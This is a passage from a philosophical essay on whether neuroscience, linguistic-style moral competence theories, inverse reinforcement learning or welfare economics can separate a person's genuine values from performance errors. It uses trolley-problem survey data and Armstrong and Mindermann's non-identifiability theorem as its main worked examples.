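Stimulating the TPJ and cutting the corpus callosum both change how much intentions count in moral judgments, but people still condemn those who cause harm. That is a reason to describe the processing of intentions as a separate input to moral evaluation. The choice of description needn't be arbitrary, because one that keeps explaining new results is better than one a theorist has simply stipulated.

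It helps much less with loyalty. Suppose researchers could block Ruth's attachment to Paul for one evening, and she then called the police. Suppose they also found that the police appeal had activated that attachment. The attachment would then be part of the process that led from the appeal to her judgement. Whether it was also part of her morality would still depend on whether we describe her as weighing harm against loyalty or as judging impartially. Both descriptions predict the same results from every experiment of this kind, so we can't choose between them by how well they explain the results.

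Greene accepts something close to this for the whole field when he writes that we identify problems as moral "on nonneuroscientific grounds". A scientist who wants to know how people handle the problems they themselves call moral can simply ask them which problems those are. But it is a difficulty for anyone who hopes to learn from the list of parts which of Ruth's processes are her values.

Even her tiredness is harder to exclude than it seemed. It may make some part of the mechanism work less well, for instance by shortening the time she keeps the cyclist in mind, even though as a general state it resembles a calculator's bad battery and the police appeal didn't cause it. The component that keeps him in mind would pass Craver's test whether she was tired or rested. We would need to know what that component does when it works properly before we could say that it worked badly that evening.

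## Moral competence and performance errors

Linguists regularly have to decide whether a speaker's brain worked badly on a particular occasion. A tired speaker of English may say "the keys to the car is on the table", although her grammar requires "are". She still knows the rule, and will probably correct the sentence if she hears it played back. Noam Chomsky called her knowledge of the language her *competence*, and her use of it, under limits of attention, memory and mood, her *performance*. If moral judgement divides in the same way, the effects of Ruth's tiredness belong to her performance, and we can leave them out of her morality for the same reason that linguists leave slips of the tongue out of a grammar.

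Limited memory causes a different kind of failure. Most people can't follow "The cyclist the driver the police wanted hit recovered", but they constantly use the rule that produces it. The rule turns "the driver hit the cyclist" into "the cyclist the driver hit". The sentence uses this rule twice, once inside the other, and listeners lose track. With pencil and paper, they can work out that the police wanted the driver, the driver hit the cyclist and the cyclist recovered. Linguists conclude that English grammar allows the sentence and that people fail to follow it because their memory is limited. This is an idealisation, because it describes what people could understand with the same grammar and a better memory, but linguists can test it by giving people pencil and paper.

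Speakers can't state most of what they know about their language. *Reviving Rawls' Linguistic Analogy* (Hauser, Young and Cushman, 2006) distinguishes *operative* knowledge, which guides what people do, from *expressed* knowledge, which they can put into words. A baseball player runs to where the ball will land without calculating its path. Children say "Frank's foolish" but never "Frank is more foolish than Joe's", though nobody teaches them to avoid it. The essay proposes that people also use some moral principles without being able to state them. If so, asking people what their principles are is a poor way to identify those principles.

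### Rawls's comparison and the moral organ

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the political philosopher John Rawls compared describing people's sense of justice with describing the "sense of grammaticalness" they have for their native language. He set aside judgements that people make hesitantly, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. He called the rest *considered judgements* and thought they were the most likely to show people's moral capacities without distortion.

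Ruth's conclusion at the end of a long shift would probably not pass Rawls's filter, but the filter is harder to apply to her loyalty. If she stays silent, she will keep a friend of fifteen years, and we would have to decide whether keeping the friendship is a gain that distorts her judgement or one of the things she is judging.

John Mikhail, a legal scholar at Georgetown University, turned Rawls's comparison into a research programme. He published an early statement of it, *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar* (1998), with the psychologists Sorrentino and Spelke. His fuller statement, *Universal moral grammar* (2007), uses concepts and models from Chomsky's linguistics to describe moral knowledge and its origin. On this view, all children start with the same innate principles, though they may grow up with different moral systems. *John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions* explains that Mikhail wants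 a set of principles that generates every possible moral intuition, as a grammar generates every possible sentence, rather than a list of people's intuitions.

Marc Hauser, then a psychologist at Harvard, popularised the idea that people have a "moral organ". He meant a specialised mental faculty, like the one Chomsky proposed for language. Such a faculty could be spread over many brain regions, so the failure to find a region devoted to morality doesn't refute him. Hauser sorts the mechanisms involved in language by whether language needs them and whether only language uses them. Ears meet neither condition, since deaf people sign and hearing people also use their ears to locate an ambulance. The ability to build phrases inside phrases seems to meet both. Reading intentions would meet only the first, since people also do it when they play poker.

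### Taking Ned through Mikhail's procedure

On Mikhail's theory, people work out the structure of an act before they judge it. A case from a survey by Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, illustrates this. Ned, walking near a railway, sees a train with failed brakes heading for five men. He can throw a switch that will temporarily send the train onto a side track. A man is standing there with his back turned, and he is heavy enough that hitting him would slow the train and give the five time to escape.

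In simplified form, the procedure has five steps:

1. **Put the events in order.** Ned throws the switch, the train turns, it hits the man, it slows down and the five escape.
2. **Work out the causes.** The train turns because Ned threw the switch, and it slows because it hit the man. Nobody asked the man, so hitting him counts as *battery*, the lawyer's word for contact without consent.
3. **Mark the effects as good or bad.** The battery and the man's death are bad, and the rescue is good.
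4. **Work out the intentions.** Without evidence to the contrary, assume that Ned is aiming at the good effect. The rescue is then his end. Whatever lies on the causal path from the switch to the rescue is a means, and any other effect is a side effect. The battery is a means. The man's death is only a side effect, because his body would slow the train even if he survived.
5. **Apply a rule.** The *principle of double effect* allows a harmful act if the harm is a side effect and not a means, the good outweighs it and no better option is available. Ned's act fails the first condition, so the procedure yields "forbidden".

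Oscar faces the same choice with one difference. On his side track, the man stands in front of a separate heavy object, and it is the object that will slow the train. The two causal paths are:

- Ned: switch → train turns → train hits man → train slows → five escape
- Oscar: switch → train turns → train hits object → train slows → five escape

Oscar's train also hits the man before it reaches the object, so the order of events doesn't distinguish the cases. But if the man weren't there, Ned's plan would fail, while Oscar's would work just as well. Hitting the man is therefore a side effect of Oscar's plan. Since the plan saves five people and Oscar has no better option, the procedure yields "permissible".

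The words "means" and "side effect" don't appear in either story, so anyone who judges the two differently must have supplied the distinction. Mikhail thinks researchers who divide morality between emotion and reason overlook this step. Science (2008) reports his argument, which Hauser shares, that the brain has to establish who did what to whom and whether the harm was intentional before emotion or reason can evaluate an act.

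Critics of the moral organ accept much of this. Greene (2018), in *Can We Understand Moral Thinking without Understanding Thinking?*, points out that anyone who hears the footbridge story has to place the man on the bridge and the five on the track, and to fill in unstated facts, such as that a man who is pushed will fall. But he regards this as part of thinking in general, and adds that scientists understand little about how it works. If he is right, most of Mikhail's procedure uses general abilities, and only the marking of good and bad and the final rule could be specific to morality.

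### The trolley surveys

Hauser and colleagues presented Ned, Oscar and two more familiar cases on a website called the Moral Sense Test from September 2003 to January 2004. About 5,000 people from 120 countries responded. The researchers compared only the first answer each person gave, so that earlier cases could not influence it.

| Person | Choice | Said it was permissible |
|---|---|---|
| Denise | Turn a train away from five people and towards one | 89% |
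| Frank | Shove a man off a footbridge to stop a train | 11% |
| Ned | Turn a train so that one man's body slows it | 56% |
| Oscar | Turn a train towards an object with one man in front of it | 72% |

The comparison of Denise with Frank used 2,646 answers, but it doesn't isolate double effect, because Frank also touches his victim and creates a new threat, whereas Denise redirects an existing one. The comparison of Ned with Oscar, which used 2,612 answers, removes both differences, so it is the better test. The gap was 78 percentage points in the first comparison and 16 in the second. This suggests that the distinction between means and side effects matters but explains only a small part of people's objection to the footbridge case.

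Ned's result is awkward for Mikhail's procedure, because 56 per cent of people permitted what it forbids. A defender could say that the majority made a performance error. To support that, she would need something like the linguist's pencil, a change that removes a known limit and leads people to condemn Ned. She could instead say that double effect is one consideration among several, and that some people give more weight to the number of lives saved. That is more plausible, but it means the rule alone doesn't determine the verdict.

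The pattern held in every group large enough to test, including men and women, people with and without religion, and people who had and had not studied moral philosophy. This is weaker evidence of a universal grammar than a sample from 120 countries would suggest, because about 84 per cent of the answers about Denise and Frank came from the United States and everyone read the cases in English.

Hauser and colleagues also asked people who had judged two cases differently to explain why. They counted an explanation as sufficient if it named any real difference between the cases, however trivial. Of 597 people who judged Denise's act permissible but not Frank's, they set aside 267 who left the answer blank or added facts to the story, for example that men walking on a railway are reckless. Among the remaining 330, 70 per cent gave no sufficient explanation. Only 41 per cent of those who had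 read moral philosophy gave one, compared with 27 per cent of the others. For Ned and Oscar, only 23 explanations were clear enough to use, and three of those were sufficient.

These answers are good evidence that many people can't state the principle behind their verdicts. The evidence is weaker because the researchers had to discard so many answers, and some of the people who added facts may really have based their judgements on them. An unconscious rule could also be learned rather than innate, since people learn to ride bicycles without being able to explain how they balance. Hauser's record is another reason for some caution. In 2012 the US Office of Research Integrity found that he had committed research misconduct in experiments with monkeys, though its findings did not concern these surveys.

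### Can competence exclude tiredness without a moral premise?

If people have moral competence, there seems to be a purely descriptive way to discard incidental computation:

1. A person's moral judgements come from a body of moral knowledge, which she uses under limits of attention, memory and mood.
2. Scientists can work out what that knowledge contains without taking a moral view.
3. That knowledge is her morality.
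4. So anything that makes her judgement depart from what the knowledge yields is incidental.

This has an advantage over looking for the model that best predicts Ruth's behaviour, which gave no reason to leave out her tiredness. Tiredness also affects her arithmetic, driving and grammar, so it is simpler to describe it once, as something that affects all of these and her morality, than to include it separately in each. Scientists would then have a reason to leave tiredness out of their description of her morality that doesn't depend on any view about what ought to count.

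The same reasoning could exclude too much. Ruth's attachment to Paul also affects whom she invites to dinner, and her dislike of seeing people hurt affects which films she watches. If affecting other activities made something incidental, loyalty and sympathy would be as incidental as tiredness. A defender could reply that a moral rule may use the attachment as an input, for instance by giving friends extra protection. But Ruth's decision about Paul fits equally well with an impartial rule disturbed by loyalty.

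Saul Kripke thought that his argument about addition, which raises the same problem for calculators, also applied to linguistics. On his view, competence is normative because it concerns what a speaker should say given what she means, not just what she is disposed to say. Linguists can answer that their division between grammar and memory predicts new facts, such as what happens when listeners get a pencil. We could similarly ask Ruth again after a night's sleep. If she changed her mind, and if rest also improved her arithmetic, we would have evidence that tiredness had interfered. But there is no equally neutral way to remove loyalty, because asking her to imagine that Paul is a stranger takes away their friendship, which may be one of the facts she thinks relevant.

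The second premise also involves some hidden moral choices. Hauser and colleagues excluded anyone who thought it permissible to let a person die when everyone could be saved without any sacrifice. Only 2.7 per cent of people failed this check, most likely through carelessness. Few people would object to excluding them, but the researchers were still using a moral judgement to decide who had been paying attention. If they had excluded everyone who put a friend before a stranger, they would have had a clearer record of impartial morality but no evidence that this was the right morality to study.

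### How much is morality like a language?

The philosopher Jesse Prinz disputes the analogy that supports the first premise. Chomsky argued that children must have innate grammatical knowledge because they hear too little to learn their language without it. Prinz thinks children get plenty of help learning morality. Parents tend to point to the victim's pain when a child hits someone and cite the rule when she breaks a convention. She could learn the difference between morality and convention from these reactions. Prinz holds that emotions, memory and the ability to understand other people are enough to explain what children learn, and that none of these evolved specifically for morality.

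Prinz also explains trolley verdicts by how strongly each act upsets people. Hauser, quoted in Science, answers strong claims of this kind by pointing out that people with damage to the vmPFC still make many normal judgements. They agree, for instance, that it's wrong to let a young daughter appear in a pornographic film to earn money for the family. This shows that a normal emotional response isn't necessary for every judgement, though the cases of childhood injury suggest that people may need one to learn their values. The comparison of Ned with Oscar counts against the idea that people object only to violent physical contact, since both men throw a switch. It doesn't refute Prinz either, because using a man as a buffer may be more upsetting to imagine.

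Even if Prinz is right about innateness, the distinction between competence and performance can still hold. Nobody is born knowing the rules of chess, but a player who knows them can make an illegal move when she is tired. Ruth could likewise have learned all her moral principles from her parents and misapplied one that evening.

Emmanuel Dupoux and Pierre Jacob raised a more damaging objection in *Universal moral grammar: a critical appraisal* (2007). They asked whether moral competence is a separate module, whether it has a grammatical structure, and whether moral diversity comes from *parameters*. In linguistics, these are the settings that are supposed to distinguish one language from another, such as whether a child learns to put the verb before its object, as in English "eat apples", or after it, as in Japanese. Dupoux and Jacob concluded that such concepts are of limited use for understanding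 moral judgement, development or diversity.

Moral differences often look more like differences in weight than in settings. Boston Review describes Mike, who can reach a wedding on time only by stealing a bus ticket from a well-dressed stranger's jacket. Most Americans say he shouldn't take it, but in Mysore, India, 85 per cent of adults and 98 per cent of children say he should. Both groups may well agree that stealing is bad and that one shouldn't miss a wedding, but disagree about which matters more. Barrett reports that people also vary in how much they care about intentions compared with outcomes, and that some researchers consider this a major difference between cultures. This matters directly for Mikhail's procedure, which requires Ned's intentions to reach a verdict.

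If morality consists largely of weights, performance errors are harder to recognise. A judgement that gives a little less weight to a broken hip doesn't stand out the way an ungrammatical sentence does. Suppose tiredness made Ruth care ten per cent less about the cyclist for one evening, while her sister always cares ten per cent less. We can call Ruth's lapse an error because it departs from her usual weighting. But if she works long shifts for twenty years, the tired weighting becomes her usual one, and it is no longer obvious which weighting is her competence.

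### Order and wording

An *order effect* occurs when people judge a case differently because of what they considered before it. A *framing effect* occurs when they respond differently to the same facts described in different words. Both look like performance errors, since few people would say that the order of questions affects whether it is permissible to kill someone.

In the best-known framing experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that threatened 600 lives. One group could save 200 people for certain or take a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, and 72 per cent chose certainty. A second group read the same options described in terms of deaths, so that either 400 people would die for certain or there was a two-in-three chance that all 600 would die. Only 22 per cent of this group chose certainty.

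Experts show such effects too. In 2012 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested hundreds of professional philosophers, along with other academics and people outside universities, and found that order affected the philosophers about as much as everyone else. The philosophers were more likely to judge pushing and switching alike if they had considered pushing first, and the order of the cases also influenced whether they later endorsed the principle of double effect. In 2015 Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some philosophers wait and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case, but this didn't reduce the effects of order or framing. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who were familiar with the problem, had expertise on it or believed they already had a stable opinion.

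Linguists also find that repeated exposure to an odd sentence can make it sound acceptable, so these results don't show that the philosophers had no moral competence. But they make it harder to say what that competence contains. A philosopher who considers the footbridge first and then refuses to switch the trolley may be feeling leftover horror, or she may have noticed, correctly, that both acts kill one person to save five. To say which order distorts her judgement, we would need to know what she would judge without distortion, which is what we were trying to find out.

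This problem arose in the Moral Sense Test with the cases of Ned and Oscar. When people judged both cases in one session, only 5.8 per cent gave different answers. Hauser and colleagues later contacted people who had seen only one case, and had either forbidden Ned's act or permitted Oscar's, and asked them to judge the other case. After an average gap of 20 weeks, 33 per cent of the 207 who replied forbade Ned's act and permitted Oscar's. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the researchers selected the second group for answers that made a split possible. Still, seeing the cases together probably made people more consistent. They may have repeated their first answer out of habit, or they may have decided that the position of a heavy object shouldn't matter. If they decided it shouldn't matter, the answers they gave when they saw both cases would be more considered, and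 the answers people gave to each case separately, which supply the evidence for double effect, would be the errors.

Some influences, such as a dirty desk, are easier to exclude from morality but may hardly exist. Science described an experiment in which students at a filthy desk judged acts more harshly than students at a clean one. But when Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin pooled experiments on this kind of disgust in 2015, the average effect was small, and it vanished when they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

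### Usage settles grammar but not what is right

Suppose linguists and psychologists solved all these problems and could describe a person's grammar and moral competence exactly. The linguists would have no further question about what is correct, because fluent speakers' shared usage determines what is grammatical. English speakers once said "thou" to a friend and now say "you", but nobody thinks that in changing the language they discovered a fact about pronouns that their ancestors had missed. If everyone in a town says "we was", then "we was" is grammatical in the town's dialect, even if a schoolteacher considers it wrong.

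Shared moral intuition doesn't obviously settle what is right. If everyone in the town approved of slavery, most of us would say that the town was wrong. But Barrett describes views, in the tradition of the sociologist Émile Durkheim, that whatever people agree on is moral. Anyone who accepts such a view can treat morality much like a dialect, but must also say that the first opponents of slavery in a society that accepted it were mistaken until they persuaded enough people.

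Mikhail's defenders can answer that the theory is meant to describe moral judgement, not justify it. It predicts that people who follow double effect will condemn Ned, and that prediction can be correct even if Ned does nothing wrong. This is a good answer to the objection about slavery, but it means that a "performance error" can only be a departure from the person's own principles. If Ruth's principles give friends special protection, she might shield Paul more reliably after a good night's sleep.

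Some philosophers want to draw moral conclusions from the theory anyway. Schwind (2017), in *Ethical intuitionism and the linguistic analogy*, argues that Mikhail's findings partly vindicate the ethics of W. D. Ross, who thought that moral theory should reflect the convictions of mature moral agents. If so, evidence about those convictions can support one moral theory over another. But Ross's view is a normative assumption, and a utilitarian who thinks that Ned and Oscar act equally well can reject it while accepting all of Mikhail's data.

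Rawls had noticed a related limit to the comparison with science. An astronomer who dislikes how the planets move can't change their motions, but a person who learns which principles guide her judgements may want to revise those judgements. If she learns that she condemns Ned and excuses Oscar because of where a heavy object stands, a correct description of her competence doesn't settle whether she ought to keep that distinction or give it up.

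## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes

Someone who distrusts people's reports of their principles can watch what they do instead. Economists infer people's preferences from their purchases, and computer scientists infer drivers' aims from recorded journeys. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both traditions in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

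Methods that infer people's aims from their behaviour look for aims that would make the recorded choices sensible, so they have to assume something about how well people pursue their aims. Assuming that people pursue them well does little harm when the methods are applied to drivers, who mostly take routes they like. It does more harm in ethics, because people often fail to do what they value, and we want to identify those failures.

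*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that a complete record of someone's behaviour is compatible with any values if we assume nothing about how she turns values into behaviour. The paper is about AI systems that learn what people want by watching them, but the proof also applies when the observer is a neuroscientist, a friend or a jury.

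### Five accounts of the same two mornings

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as two parts. The *reward*, R, is her aims written as numbers between −1 and 1, one for each action in each situation. The *planner*, p, is the rule that turns those aims into behaviour, and it contains all her skill, bias and confusion. Her *policy*, π, lists what she does in every situation. A planner and a reward are compatible with her behaviour if

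p(R) = π

Suppose Martin walks through a station every morning. When he is late, he walks past a man who has collapsed on the stairs, and when he has time, he stops to help. Suppose also that these are the only two situations he ever faces. The table gives five pairs, with invented rewards, that all produce this behaviour.

| Account of Martin | What his planner does | Late: stop / walk on | With time: stop / walk on |
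|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried helper | Picks the higher number, but when late counts only a quarter of the value of stopping | 0.8 / 0.3 | 0.8 / 0.3 |
| Perfect maximiser | Picks the higher number | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Perfect minimiser | Picks the lower number | 0 / −1 | −1 / 0 |
| Fixed rule | Ignores the numbers: "walk on if late, otherwise stop" | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Reversed helper | Changes the sign of every number, then does what the hurried helper does | −0.8 / −0.3 | −0.8 / −0.3 |

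The hurried helper always values stopping (0.8) more than walking on (0.3). When he is late, though, he counts only a quarter of the value of stopping, which is 0.2, so he walks on. Most people would find this account natural. The perfect maximiser never makes a mistake, because he wants to walk on when late and to stop when he has time. The perfect minimiser gets the worse result every time. The man with the fixed rule wants nothing. The reversed helper dislikes stopping, so in his case the mistake was to help.

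These differences would matter to a friend who wanted to help Martin live by his values. She would urge the hurried helper to slow down, leave the perfect maximiser alone, and try to stop the reversed helper from helping anyone again. But she could not tell from Martin's behaviour which of these he was.

The general theorem has a short proof. For any policy and any reward, we can define a planner that produces that policy whatever reward it receives. That planner and that reward are compatible with the behaviour, so the behaviour excludes no reward. Armstrong and Mindermann use a related result, proved by Tom Everitt and colleagues in 2017, to show how harmful it could be not to know the reward. Whatever someone does on Martin's behalf, there is some reward under which her loss is at least half the maximum possible.

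Watching Martin for longer wouldn't help, because the theorem already assumes we know his whole policy. Listening to him doesn't help by itself either, because speech is also behaviour. If he says that evening, "I should have stopped," he may be the hurried helper expressing regret at walking on or the perfect maximiser seeking sympathy. To treat the remark as evidence of his values, we have to assume he is sincere and knows himself fairly well.

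A planner also contains beliefs, and people with opposite aims can act the same way if their beliefs differ. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a full house at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think her cards are probably better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, because he seems confident, that he holds the only two cards that could beat her. Knowing how she reached her decision might tell us which explanation is right, if we could work out what each step in her brain represented.

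### When people plan well

People's behaviour leaves some doubt about what they value, even when they plan perfectly. Suppose we add a bonus to a traveller's reward when she reaches a town and subtract it when she leaves, adjusting for the delay. Her best route stays the same, so we can't tell from her journeys whether the bonus was there.

Rawat and Rust give a cruder example, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of how often the person does it. If Martin stopped for 80 per cent of the people he saw in trouble, stopping would have a reward of −0.22 and walking on would have a reward of −1.61. The standard model of choice would then predict exactly how often he stops, but only because the rewards restate the 80 per cent.

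Researchers can reduce this kind of doubt by watching people in different circumstances. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing such a person in two sufficiently different environments is enough to identify their rewards up to a constant. More environments don't resolve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because a planner could go wrong in a different way in each.

Even knowing how someone plans may not be enough to infer what they value. People seem to discount the future *hyperbolically*: a short delay sharply reduces the value of a reward, and further delay reduces it more slowly. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, found that the behaviour of such people generally reveals too little about their reward to work out which course of action would serve it best.

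Every method of this kind therefore needs an assumed link between preferences and behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this link a behavioural model, and notes that a complete one for humans would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science. Sometimes researchers can assume the reward instead. In one study in Rawat and Rust's survey, researchers assumed that professional tennis players want to win, and could then infer what the players believed about where to serve. We can't assume Martin's morality in the same way, because it is what we are trying to find.

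### Why the simplest account doesn't help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. They argue that choosing the simplest account of a person by this measure would not lead us to the one we find reasonable.

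Suppose the shortest program for everything Martin would ever do is 1,000,000 bits long. Any compatible pair also produces this behaviour when we run the planner on the reward. If the instruction to do so takes 100 bits, every compatible pair must be at least 999,900 bits long. We can build the perfect maximiser, the perfect minimiser or the fixed rule directly from the behaviour. The maximiser's reward, for example, is 1 for whatever Martin does and 0 for anything else. If this adds 200 bits, each of these crude pairs is at most 1,000,200 bits long, which is within 300 bits of the shortest possible pair. The numbers are invented, but the proof has the same structure.

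The result depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the reasonable pair had the code "0" and every other pair had a very long one. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as changing a sign or picking the largest number, can be written as short programs.

They also conjecture that the reasonable pair is much longer than the crude ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For instance, people will pay more for goods after thinking about an irrelevant high number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The crude pairs contain no such details. One referee wrote in the 2018 NeurIPS reviews that an earlier version of the paper had not justified this step, although the authors' reply persuaded the referee to raise the paper's score.

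I think the conjecture is the weakest part of the argument.

The length of the reasonable pair matters only compared with the shortest program for the behaviour. That program might consist of Martin's values and his imperfect planner, since something in his brain produces what he does. The crude pairs would then contain the reasonable pair and be slightly longer than it, so Occam's razor would favour the reasonable one.

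Even then, the reversed helper would remain a problem. An engineer can describe the same heating system as maximising comfort or minimising discomfort, and neither description is much longer. The hurried helper and the reversed helper also differ only in their signs, and nothing in either program shows which numbers are good for Martin. Somebody has to add the assumption that a higher reward is better for him. That assumption would exclude the reversed helper, and a few more would exclude the crude pairs. Mixtures would remain possible, such as a Martin who maximises on weekdays and follows a fixed rule at weekends.

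Physicists can ignore rival theories that make identical predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, describes a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could distinguish this theory from Einstein's, so an astronaut could navigate equally well with either. The five accounts of Martin also make identical predictions, but a friend who acted on the wrong one could do him serious harm.

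### What a normative assumption adds

Two assumptions are enough to pick the hurried helper out of the table:

1. When Martin has time, he does what he values more.
2. Being late doesn't change how much he values stopping or walking on.

The first assumption excludes the perfect minimiser, the reversed helper and the man with the fixed rule, who values both actions equally. The second excludes the perfect maximiser, whose values change when he is late. Together, they imply that Martin values stopping more on both mornings, so walking on was the mistake. They don't show how much more he values it.

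Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions because they specify which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Both might be ordinary psychological hypotheses if "values" just means whatever guides a person's unhurried choices. But that definition already gives calm choices authority over hurried ones, and Martin's behaviour can't justify it.

An experiment from 1973 shows why people might reject the second assumption. The psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson sent seminary students past a man slumped in a doorway. Of those with time to spare, 63 per cent offered help, compared with 10 per cent of those who believed they were late. Darley and Batson thought that some of the hurried students hadn't realised the man might need help. Others seemed torn between stopping for him and getting to where the experimenter was depending on them to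 be.

A student who didn't take in the man's condition fits the second assumption well, because hurry disrupted his thinking without changing his values. For a student who was torn, being late created a reason to walk on, because stopping would let somebody down. We can still say that he chose wrongly, but only by claiming that a stranger's need should have outweighed the appointment. This is the same kind of dispute as the one over Ruth's loyalty.

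People judge each other's mistakes every day and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some normative assumptions. But the agreement has limits. The two cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and an experiment in which some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Shared assumptions may be enough to identify a misread timetable as a mistake but not to classify loyalty as a value or a mistake.

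### Goetz's moth and lecturer

Armstrong and Mindermann treat a person as a planner and a reward, and ask whether anyone could recover the two from her behaviour. In 2010 Phil Goetz, a writer from the same online community as Yudkowsky, had questioned this kind of division because he thought brains have no principled line between preferences, beliefs and procedures. He thought philosophers wrongly modelled the mind on geometry, with values as fixed statements and thinking as a separate procedure for drawing conclusions from them.

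One of Goetz's examples is a moth that steers by keeping the moon at a constant angle. This makes the moth fly straight because the moon is so far away, but steering by a nearby lamp in the same way makes it circle the lamp. Goetz asked whether the moth believes the lamp is the moon, has a preference about the moon, or just has a motor routine. He knew biologists disputed this account of moths, but thought the same question would arise under other accounts.

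Goetz's other example is an "allegedly true" story about a psychology lecturer who paced while he taught. His students decided to look interested whenever he moved to the left and bored whenever he moved to the right. By the end of term he was giving whole lectures from the front left corner, and he was surprised when they asked him why. Perhaps the lecturer had a bias towards the left, or a preference for attentive students. If he kept standing there the next term, with students who knew nothing about it, perhaps the preference had become a bias. Goetz concluded that there was no right answer to whether it was a bias or a preference.

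He also argued that our intuitions about such cases follow no consistent rule. We don't call people mistaken for having sex with contraception, although sexual desire evolved because it led to children. So we seem to go by what people enjoy, not by why the enjoyment evolved. But by that rule, a taste for sugar and fat is also a genuine value, even where it makes people ill. One commenter accepted this and replied that people also value their health, which can outweigh the taste. This sensible reply makes one of Goetz's conflicts look like an ordinary trade-off between two values.

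Goetz's examples are better evidence that the line is blurred than that there is no right answer. No exact second separates day from night, but midnight is clearly night. Goetz himself relied on clear cases when he denied that spinal reflexes could count as preferences and gave his own ranking of Bach and Berg as an example of a preference.

We could also answer many questions about the lecturer, such as whether he would return to the middle of the room if students there paid more attention, and whether he would move once he knew what they had done. A lecturer who moved as soon as attention shifted would differ from one who stayed in the corner for years in front of bored students. That difference is a fact about the lecturer, even though Goetz's labels are too coarse to describe it.

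Even with these facts, we can't tell whether a habit he never noticed belongs to his values. We would need a rule, for example that a tendency doesn't count if he would drop it on learning where it came from. Here Goetz is right that the brain doesn't supply the classification, and Chappell made a similar point earlier about computations. But the question can have a right answer once we state the rule.

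Goetz proposed that the only preferences we can determine without ambiguity are the ones people act on. But behaviour doesn't determine those either, by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Treating whatever a person does as what she prefers means choosing the perfect maximiser in the table. It also makes mistakes impossible, as they are for Yudkowsky's calculator, which computes whatever it is going to display.

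Goetz then argued that a value is a combination of knowledge, procedures and surroundings, so changing any of them changes the value. That seems too strict, because the lecturer wouldn't acquire new values just by moving to a different classroom. Goetz was more moderate in his closing summary, where he wrote that the number of value systems that fit what we know of people grows as we move further from familiar minds and surroundings.

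### Discarding suspect choices

Economists have a practical reason to separate values from mistakes. They traditionally judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's own preferences, which they infer from choices. This method fails when people's choices change for reasons that seem irrelevant, such as the order in which a cafeteria displays its food.

In 2009 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a rule for such cases. They defined a choice situation as a set of options and the conditions in which someone chooses, such as the order of display. Under their rule, one option is better than another if the person never chooses the other when both are available. Before applying the rule, an economist may remove choices she has good reason to distrust.

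Suppose Nadia eats in the cafeteria 30 times, and fruit, cake and crisps are always on offer. Fruit comes first on 15 days and cake on the other 15, and she always takes whichever comes first. She never takes crisps, so under the rule, fruit and cake are both better for her than crisps. The rule doesn't rank fruit against cake, because she has chosen each when the other was available.

Now suppose that on nine of the cake days a sign hid the fruit. Nadia didn't know that she could have it, so those choices are poor evidence that she prefers cake. But removing them leaves six days on which she saw both and took cake, and even one would be enough to prevent a ranking. The result then depends on what else the economist removes:

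| Choices removed | Choices left | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 fruit, 15 cake | No ranking of fruit and cake |
| The nine cake choices made when a sign hid the fruit | 15 fruit, 6 cake | No ranking of fruit and cake |
| Every choice made when cake came first | 15 fruit | Fruit is better |
| Every choice made when fruit came first | 15 cake | Cake is better |

The rule has two advantages. It gives no ranking when the evidence conflicts, and its rankings can't be circular. If fruit were better than cake, cake better than crisps and crisps better than fruit, Nadia would have no best choice at a counter that offered all three.

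The weakness of this approach is the step that removes choices. Bernheim and Rangel wanted to base that step on evidence that the person's thinking had gone wrong. They gave the example of American visitors to Britain who look left before crossing the road and step in front of a car coming from the right. Nobody infers that these visitors wanted to be hit. Evidence of a malfunction is much harder to find when Nadia sees both the fruit and the cake and takes whichever comes first.

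In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the economist assumes that Nadia's planner works properly in the choices that remain. If we apply the rule to Martin, stopping counts as better when we remove his hurried choices, and walking on counts as better when we remove his unhurried ones. We can't tell from his behaviour which to remove.

### The rational agent inside the customer

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object to the whole practice of reconstructing the preferences people would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly. They call this *preference purification*. According to the abstract, it implicitly treats a human being as a rational agent "trapped in an outer psychological" layer. On this picture, Nadia has a settled inner ranking of fruit and cake, and the order of display interferes with it.

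Infante and colleagues test this picture by imagining a cafeteria customer who reasons perfectly but whose feelings are unchanged. His choice might still depend on how the food is displayed. Cake may tempt him more when it is in front of him, and a desire that varies with what someone sees is not an error of logic. Better reasoning would stop Nadia from overlooking the fruit behind the sign, but it might not give her a single ranking of fruit and cake.

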